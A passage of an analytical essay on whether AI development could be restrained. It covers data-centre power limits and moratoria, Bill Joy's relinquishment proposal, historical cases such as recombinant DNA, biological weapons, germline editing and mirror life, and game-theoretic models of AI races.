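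Existing grids could also supply more than they do now. Operators build them for a few hours of extreme demand, which leaves spare capacity at most other times. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could take 76 GW of extra load if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, the equivalent of 22 hours at full consumption. Few data centres do this yet, and it is technically difficult during training, when thousands of chips have to work in step.

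But CSIS is right that a shortage of equipment such as turbines can delay a particular site for years, however much the developer is willing to spend. CSIS and Epoch differ mainly over whether there are enough workarounds to keep such delays from affecting the total. So far, the evidence favours Epoch. According to its figures, the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it doubled about every 13 months in the six years before that. A severe national shortage of power should have slowed this growth, but it sped up. These figures cover only the best-placed projects, however, and smaller developers may be having a much harder time.

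Other inputs may run short before energy does. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. It also thinks that in 2026 the largest technology companies will spend almost all the cash they generate on equipment.

China has the opposite problem. It is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, but not of electricity. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Rui Ma, the founder of a media company that covers Chinese technology, toured the country's AI centres in 2025 and reported that people there considered electricity a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Yet in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China had 15%. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the capacity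 of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China obtained more advanced chips, it could probably power them faster than the United States could. American companies use this prospect to argue for faster power-plant construction, but it also means that an American electricity shortage would hold back the United States more than China.

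### Projecting the largest site to 2030

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times each year from 2019 to 2025, while their power needs grew 2.0 times. The middle column below projects that annual doubling in power forward from Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025. The right-hand column gives the largest sites from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch's published figures cover only the computing hardware, while Pilz's cover the whole facility. Multiplying Epoch's figures by 1.2 to 1.4, the range it uses for cooling and other losses, makes the two comparable.

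| Date | Projected power | Largest site, whole facility |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.30 GW | Colossus, 0.30 GW |
| September 2026 | 0.85 GW | Colossus 2, 1.1 to 1.3 GW (946 MW of hardware) |
| November 2026 | 0.95 GW | New Carlisle, about 1.2 GW (1,037 MW of hardware) |
| May 2028 | 2.7 GW | Fairwater Wisconsin, about 2.7 GW (planned) |
| June 2030 | 11.4 GW | None this large on Epoch's list |

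Pilz and colleagues project 9 GW for June 2030 because they use a more exact doubling time of 13 months rather than 12. With either doubling time, the largest sites of late 2026 were somewhat ahead of the trend. The lead could be a measurement error, since Epoch expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, but there is no sign that the largest sites are falling behind. Construction already under way would keep them on the trend until 2028.

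The last two years of the projection are much more doubtful. A single 9 GW site would need more power than the largest power plant in the United States can generate, which is about 7 GW. Developers could instead link several data centres by fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites and thousands of kilometres, though it expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this.

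### What would happen if power stopped growing

If the power available to the leading developers never grew again, their models would still improve, because engineers would keep making chips that do more with each watt and researchers would keep finding better training methods. Effective compute combines these two gains by measuring how much computing an older method would have needed to get the same result.

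Performance grows 2.5 times a year while power grows 2.0 times, so hardware becomes 1.25 times more efficient each year. Training methods are commonly estimated to become about 3 times more efficient each year. One source of this estimate, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Effective compute would therefore grow 1.25 × 3 = 3.75 times a year if power were frozen, and 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times if power kept doubling.

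| Power | Gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 3 times a year | 7.5 times a year | 2.3 years |
| Frozen | 3 times a year | 3.75 times a year | 3.5 years |
| Frozen | 1.5 times a year | 1.9 times a year | 7.3 years |
| Frozen | 9 times a year | 11.25 times a year | 1.9 years |

A freeze would thus delay a hundredfold gain by about 14 months if nothing else changed. The figure of 1.25 is probably a little low. Pilz and colleagues measured efficiency directly and got 1.34, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing capacity has been doubling every seven months and its power every ten, which implies about 1.4.

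The gain from better methods matters far more, and nobody knows how a freeze would affect it. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs. If experiments became scarce, the annual gain might fall to about 1.5 times, as in the third row. But if AI systems doubled the pace at which researchers find better methods, the annual gain would be 3 × 3 = 9 times, as in the fourth row, and growth would stay above its old rate even with power frozen. METR's researchers reported a rough doubling of the overall pace at Anthropic, but they did not measure it under a freeze.

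The example also assumes that developers replace their chips every year to get the full gain in efficiency, which would be extremely expensive. And it treats all power as if it went to one purpose, when most of AI's electricity goes to answering users. Training Grok 4 took about 0.2% of the electricity AI used in 2025, so a company short of power could still enlarge its training runs for years by serving fewer customers. It would lose revenue, but it might accept that if it expected to reach superintelligence first.

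### Data-centre moratoria

Refusing to connect a data centre to the grid is a decision, unlike a shortage of turbines. Several governments have refused, mostly to protect their grids, and their experience shows what such a refusal can achieve.

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It resumed in 2022 with a small scheme that favoured efficient designs, and the following year it awarded about 80 MW to four operators. Meanwhile, developers built heavily in Johor, across the border in Malaysia. The Dutch government stopped issuing permits for the largest data centres for nine months in 2022, then replaced the halt with rules that restrict them to a few areas. Around the same time, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres near Dublin. Data centres' share of Irish electricity use still rose, because sites that already had contracts kept adding computers.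 In December 2025 the Irish regulator reopened connections to developers who provide their own generation or storage.

Many US counties and towns have paused permits while they write planning rules. They have unusual leverage over AI companies because 19 of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the country are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA). Lawsuits now claim that such moratoria are unconstitutional. Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026, but OpenAI's site at Abilene, one of the three largest in the world, was still running in November, since a pause in approvals affects only future projects. Developers take almost two years to build a working data centre on empty land, so the main effect of a pause in 2026 would appear in 2028.

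These moratoria have not reduced the number of projects worldwide. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counts 84 new proposals for data centres of more than 100 MW in the first half of 2026, a total it describes as historically high despite growing opposition. North America's share of the proposed power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Opposition may have pushed some projects abroad, though the change could equally reflect new enthusiasm elsewhere. The largest proposals would generate all their own power, so grid operators would have no control over them, but planning authorities still would.

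A county can protect its residents' bills and air by getting a developer to build elsewhere, but that does not prevent superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium in December 2025, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Congress has not enacted one, and developers could still build abroad if it did.

Even a worldwide limit on power would have to keep tightening. If effective compute grows 3.75-fold a year on constant power, a regulator would have to cut the permitted power by about 73% every year to hold compute level. A limit that began at 1 GW would fall to about 5 MW after four years. A 1 GW site is visible from space and needs its own substations, but a 5 MW data centre could pass for an ordinary office building's computer centre. Restricting electricity is therefore useful for a few years, but a longer halt would have to control the chips and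 the training itself.

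## Giving up a dangerous technology: the proposal of 2000 and the historical record

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the American computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) proposed giving up whole lines of research because of where they might lead, a far more drastic step than a data-centre moratorium. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written software that helped build the early internet, so readers could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He argued that three fields were becoming too dangerous to develop freely: genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included machines as intelligent as people.

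### Why Joy thought arms control was no longer enough

Joy's worry began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage about people who let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". Butler had made much the same argument about dependence. When Joy turned the page, he learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but could not dismiss his reasoning.

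Joy's argument began with what had made earlier weapons controllable. A government that wanted nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and other countries could detect the radioactivity from a test. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. Joy expected the new technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, which would allow small groups or even individuals to cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

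The number of people able to cause a disaster matters even if nearly all of them are careful. Suppose each party with the means has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in any given year. If ten governments have the means, the yearly risk is one in 100,000. If 100,000 laboratories do, it is nearly one in ten.

Self-replication would make each accident worse. A bomb explodes once, but a device or organism that copies itself every hour would become nearly 17 million in a day. Joy thought this made the new technologies different in kind from nuclear weapons. He also noted that companies were developing them for sale, whereas government laboratories had developed most weapons of mass destruction.

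Joy considered defences and rejected them. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had suggested filling the environment with tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought moving into space would leave most people behind, and those who left might take the problem with them. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

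Joy acknowledged that this would be hard. Humanity would have to agree on what to give up. Inspectors would have to check companies and computer networks as well as military sites, on an unprecedented scale, and companies would accept this only with new protection for their trade secrets. Joy also expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists would need something like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues who broke it. He added that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from permitted work, the harder it is to verify that people have stopped, a principle that applies to every case of restraint.

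His forecasts have a mixed record. He expected electronics made from single molecules to become enormously lucrative by 2010 and machines that assemble things atom by atom to become possible by about 2020, but neither happened. His prediction that computers would be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030 looks much better. If governments had followed his advice in 2000, they would have given up nanotechnology partly to avoid a danger that has not arisen.

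### The replies of Dertouzos and Kurzweil

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought such errors were unavoidable. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he recalled that engineers built shared computers in 1963 to spread the cost of a $2 million processor, and that the American defence research agency built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which was not why anyone had started them. He doubted that people could say, even in hindsight, whether cars had been good for society. He concluded that nobody could judge in advance which technologies to forgo, and that research should continue until people had evidence of danger rather than only imagining it.

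This is a good argument against confident forecasts, but it applies to forecasts of benefits too. It also assumes that waiting is safe. Dertouzos wanted people to stay "ready to stop, when danger is imminent", which works only if they can recognise the danger in time, and Wiener had already explained why they might not. Kurzweil then replied in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* that people don't need to foresee every use of biotechnology to see that it would be dangerous if every college laboratory could make a new pathogen.

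Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, he argued that abandoning broad fields would deny treatment to millions of sick people and would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that did it. He also thought it would be hard to define what to abandon, since nanotechnology, for instance, is the result of many industries making their products smaller rather than a single project. A ban would drive the work underground, he argued, leaving the expertise to terrorists and others who ignore ethics and regulation.

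In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called voluntary relinquishment by six billion people a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercion would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil similarly wrote in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields.

Kurzweil instead wanted "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which people give up a particular dangerous step and keep the rest of the field. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to copy itself in a natural environment. Another was to design replicators without their own instructions, so that each would have to get them from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He added in a reply to Joy in Wired that this would not solve the problem by itself but would gain time to develop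 defences.

Kurzweil's alternative shares a problem he saw in Joy's, since he also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His claim that work would go underground is strongest for things a few people can make in a basement. If the work needs a factory and thousands of specialists, hiding it means doing much less of it. He also took too much reassurance from computer viruses, whose damage he put at far less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers and networks. Defenders have been able to learn from thousands of viruses that did limited harm, but they might not get a second chance against a lethal replicator.

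Joy and Kurzweil agreed that some technologies were too dangerous to build but disagreed about how much else people would have to give up to avoid building them. The answer varies by technology, because it depends on whether there is a recognisable dangerous step, whether people can be kept from taking it, and what they lose by not taking it.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s, biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg at Stanford University was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and that biologists use in most of their experiments. Berg put the work on hold because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's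 *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

Berg's private decision did not stop anyone else. In 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, using a small ring of DNA called a plasmid. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

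In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to prevent the molecules from spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, although they had more to gain from the method than almost anyone.

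Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, everyone complied. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict rules. The main principle, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises it, was to match containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

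The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. They also required riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria. On average, only one in 100 million of these bacteria could survive outside the laboratory, so a spill of ten billion would leave about a hundred alive.

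The NIH could enforce its rules without a new law because it paid for most of the research and could withdraw the money. Congress never passed a law, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, temporarily halted the riskier experiments and then passed its own ordinance in 1977. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. They add that the early fears now seem greatly overstated and that the NIH later relaxed many of the rules.

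Biologists gave up two kinds of experiment for about seven months, which is a very mild form of fine-grained relinquishment. It required no tyranny, and nobody is known to have continued the experiments in secret. But the scientists faced little temptation, since they could do other experiments in the meantime and expected to resume these later. They also didn't have to resist a large industry, because Genentech, the first company set up to exploit the method, was founded only in 1976.

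### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

Joy's main evidence that countries could relinquish a technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy explained that the decision rested on the fact that these weapons took enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could easily copy them. A country that pioneered them would therefore be doing research that its enemies could use. The United States also gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

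Nixon's decision helped make possible the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, and 188 states have joined it, but it has no system of verification. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so the same equipment may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent.

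The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme. Within about two years, it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the site, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. That year Matthew Meselson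 of Harvard took a team to Sverdlovsk. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

Joy called the American decision a "shining example", but his account leaves out the Soviet violation, which Yeltsin had admitted eight years earlier. That violation weakens the case for relying on signed treaties. The Soviet Union kept a forbidden programme hidden for nearly twenty years, even after an accident killed dozens of people in a major city. It hid the programme inside a legitimate industry, where Joy had warned that verification would be hardest.

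The treaty still seems to have been worthwhile. Imperiale and Casadevall note that there are no documented cases of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since it came into force. This is probably due in part to soldiers' doubts about weapons that can infect their own side. The United States also kept its promise without harm, because the Soviet stockpile never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. A country that kept a similar promise about superintelligence might fare worse if a rival cheated.

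### Human germline editing before and after 2018

Changes to an embryo's DNA are called germline edits because the resulting person can pass them on to children. CRISPR, a technique from 2012 for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such edits fairly cheap. In 2015, groups of scientists published letters urging colleagues not to start pregnancies with edited embryos. That December, an international summit in Washington declared that doing so would be irresponsible until there was evidence of safety and broad social agreement. *Trust in Science* points out that this closely followed the 1970s pattern of informal talks, a published letter and then a conference.

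Chinese guidelines prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, but they carried little penalty and did not stop He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. A third child was born the following year. Investigators said he had forged the ethical approval.

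Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. Jon Cohen's 2019 account in *Science* describes a "circle of trust" whose members mostly voiced doubts in private, if at all, and did not alert the authorities. Joy had asked scientists to report each other even at great personal sacrifice, but some of these scientists kept quiet when speaking up would have required only a modest one.

Enforcement became tougher after the breach. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. No other researcher had publicly claimed such a birth by 2025. But that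 year an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe, which suggests that its investors do not expect the prohibition to be permanent.

Restraint in editing the genes of human embryos has been fairly easy because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. It could also continue after a failure, because the births of three children with edited genes, though a grave matter for those children, did not make a fourth such birth any harder to prevent.

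### Mirror life since December 2024

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and several groups had hoped to build a whole mirror cell eventually.

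In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science* called *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium in time to stop it. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. If it could live on nutrients without handedness, it might spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. The scientists recommended that nobody try to create one and that funders not pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped.

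This is the closest example of what Joy wanted, because the scientists acted before the technology existed. Restraint was also easy to support, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and its expected benefits were small. Drug makers are interested in mirror-image molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. Two years of restraint is weak evidence of what will happen in the 2030s, since nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in that time anyway.

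People already disagree about where to draw the line. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be valuable for producing mirror-image drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Kurzweil's fine-grained approach depends on giving up the last step while keeping those before it, but each permitted step makes the last one easier and more tempting.

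### A nuclear aircraft that cost too much

Countries also abandon technologies for reasons that have little to do with danger. From 1946, the United States tried to develop a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. In the 1950s, the air force flew a working reactor aboard a converted B-36 bomber 47 times, though conventional engines always powered the plane. President John F. Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961, telling Congress that it had taken 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect.

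People worried about a crash, and shielding the crew from radiation added weight that made the aircraft less practical. But the programme ended mainly because missiles and mid-air refuelling could do the same job at lower cost. The superpowers needed no treaty or inspectors, because neither wanted such an aircraft.

Restraint of this kind lasts only while the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. A nuclear-powered cruise missile has no crew to protect. The United States tested engines for one and also abandoned that project in 1964, but Russia announced one in 2018 and says it flew about 14,000 km in a test in October 2025.

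### How common restraint has been

Individual cases cannot show how often people resist a tempting technology, and researchers have tried to collect more of them in two surveys. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as situations in which someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that its researchers investigated, eleven plausible ones that they did not, and three examples of other failures to pursue a profitable technology.

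The cases investigated look impressive at first. Geoengineering (here, cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere) might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, about a thousand times its cost. Countries that refuse nuclear power may lose $1 billion to $10 billion and thousands of lives a year. Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have saved trillions of dollars during the Covid pandemic by getting vaccines approved sooner.

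It is much less clear that anyone felt tempted on that scale. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance. A country that paid for geoengineering would keep only part of the gain, because a cooler planet benefits everyone. A vaccine maker might not have earned much more by selling doses two months earlier. The same post suggests that regulators hold back partly because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good.

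The cases do show how early restraint can sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering prevented even small experiments, then cited the lack of evidence that it was safe. That restraint depended on a small scientific community with a strong taboo on the subject. After a prominent essay broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers about geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled a far longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but he says that many need much more investigation and that his ratings are subjective. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes a selection of them. The most important may be nuclear weapons. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Many of these states could rely instead on a nuclear-armed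 ally for protection, and the ally could threaten to withdraw it, as the United States did when South Korea pursued a bomb in the 1970s.

Some of the other cases look doubtful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much further without a long stop. He lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have since shown that the authorities restricted guns without abolishing them, and that many farmers kept them to scare off animals. He attributes the end of Excalibur, an American plan for a space laser powered by a nuclear explosion, to concerns about risk and treaties. The laser had also failed to perform as its supporters claimed.

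Both surveys have a selection problem. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint, and nobody has made a matching list of temptations that people gave in to. Maas's 160 cases would be one in ten if there were 1,600 comparable temptations in all, but one in a hundred if there were 16,000. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. Weapons that people build become famous, while those that nobody builds get little attention, and later writers tend to assume they could never have worked. The surveys are therefore evidence against the inevitability thesis as a universal rule, but they cannot be used to estimate the odds that people will refrain from building any new technology.

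### What AI has in common with these cases

| Case | Incentive to go ahead | Capable actors | Visibility of violations | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific prestige at first, a large industry later | Dozens of laboratories | Fair, since scientists publish results | Other experiments, then safer methods | Seven months, then rules that loosened |
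| Biological weapons | Moderate for states with nuclear weapons | Dozens of states | Poor, since legal work looks similar | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Over 50 years in the US; the USSR never stopped before 1992 |
| Germline editing | Small for most families | Hundreds of clinics and laboratories | Poor until someone talks | Embryo screening | About three years before the first known breach |
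| Mirror bacteria | Small | A few groups, none yet able | Uncertain | Chemically made mirror molecules | Two years so far |
| Nuclear aircraft | Large at first, then small | Two states | Good for test flights | Missiles and refuelling | Since 1961 for American bombers |

None of the cases in the table combines a large incentive, poor substitutes and long restraint. This fits what Barnett and his co-authors concluded about technologies with overwhelming advantages. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they give little reason to expect companies to give up superintelligence as readily as biologists gave up mirror bacteria.

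AI differs most from the technologies that were successfully given up in the financial incentive to build it. AI Impacts estimated annual funding for AI at around $100 billion in 2023. In 2026, four American companies alone planned to invest about $725 billion, much of it in data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Maas also observes in a Verfassungsblog essay that states have found it easier to abandon technologies that bring no profit until they are finished. A nuclear bomber, for example, could not be sold half-built, but AI companies can sell every model they develop on the way to superintelligence.

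Forbidden AI work may look like permitted work, and the same kind of resemblance helped the Soviet Union to cheat. AI Impacts notes that a data centre training a new model could be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. The dangerous step is also hard to define. Biologists could name two types of experiment in a single page, but nobody knows which training run would produce a system that people can no longer control.

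In other respects, AI is easier to restrain than the technologies Joy feared. Knowledge alone isn't enough to train a frontier model, and only a few companies and countries have the necessary chips and electricity. This makes frontier models more like nuclear weapons than like a pathogen made in a college laboratory, at least until more efficient methods reduce the amount of computing required.

A trained model, though, does fit Joy's description, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it at almost no cost. The American case against biological weapons therefore applies quite well to AI, since the leading developer pays for expensive research and thieves or imitators get the result cheaply. Easy copying also means that restraint has to come before training, as it did with mirror life.

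Like a mirror bacterium, superintelligence could threaten whoever makes it. This may be the best reason for hope, since people need little persuading to avoid something that would kill them. But Adamala and her colleagues could explain in molecular detail why an immune system might fail against one, and many specialists accepted the explanation. AI researchers have not reached similar agreement about loss of control.

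The harm a single failure could do also matters. Restraint on germline editing continued after He Jiankui broke it, and the ban on biological weapons outlasted the Soviet programme that violated it. AI Impacts warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as nuclear safety rules have been would not be enough. A government that remembers Biopreparat may also ask what it would lose by keeping its word while a rival secretly carried on.

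## Why rivals may build what neither wants: models from 2013 to 2026

If superintelligence could destroy whoever builds it, two governments that understood this might both prefer that nobody build it. They could still both build it if each expected the other to. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when this would happen.

### Two games that differ in one number

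Suppose that states A and B each decide whether to pause or race. The tables give A's payoff first and then B's, and higher numbers are better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each by pausing. Promises don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own.

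This is a trust game, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 12 to 2. A now does best by matching B's choice. The outcomes in which both pause or both race are stable, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, A should pause if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will.

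If each state would rather race while its rival pauses than have both pause, the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop it needs penalties big enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. If each would prefer a shared pause, it is a trust game, and the two states only have to convince each other that they will comply.

Some models reach this result because of what they leave out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down alone always loses on that measure, because the formula has no term for a disaster that would hit both countries. The model's prisoner's dilemma comes from that formula, so it isn't evidence that governments face one.

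### The race model of 2013

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

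A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams. Enmity runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum ability of 2. It gives the chance of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
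| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the extra risk a team takes matters only if that team wins. A team's chance of winning falls from a half with one rival to a fifth with four, so it has less to lose by neglecting safety and just as much to gain by overtaking a rival.

The race is more dangerous when teams know each other's abilities, because they can tell when it is close. If all abilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Teams that don't know how close the race is have to choose a level that suits the average case.

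However, extra teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own abilities and ability matters much more than risk-taking. With a maximum ability of 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Less enmity always reduces the danger. Halving it cuts the 42% in the table to 23%.

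The model leaves out the option to stop, so one team always builds the AI. It also assumes that a team with maximum enmity considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, whereas most governments would presumably rather lose to a rival than see everyone die.

### A model in which states can pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) changes both of these assumptions. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The mathematics is public, though, so anyone can check whether the conclusions follow.

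Two states each choose to race or pause. The model has four main quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leading state is ahead. It is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, has no upper limit. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states.
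- Uncertainty, σ, is how unpredictable the result of the race is.

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x. At parity this is 50%. With σ at 0.1, a gap of 0.2 raises it to 88%.

A state that pauses has a safety level, *s*, of 1, so it never causes a catastrophe. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control. Racing against a paused rival helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. If the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

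In this model, a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, slowly and safely, so the pause is closer to slowing down than to a moratorium.

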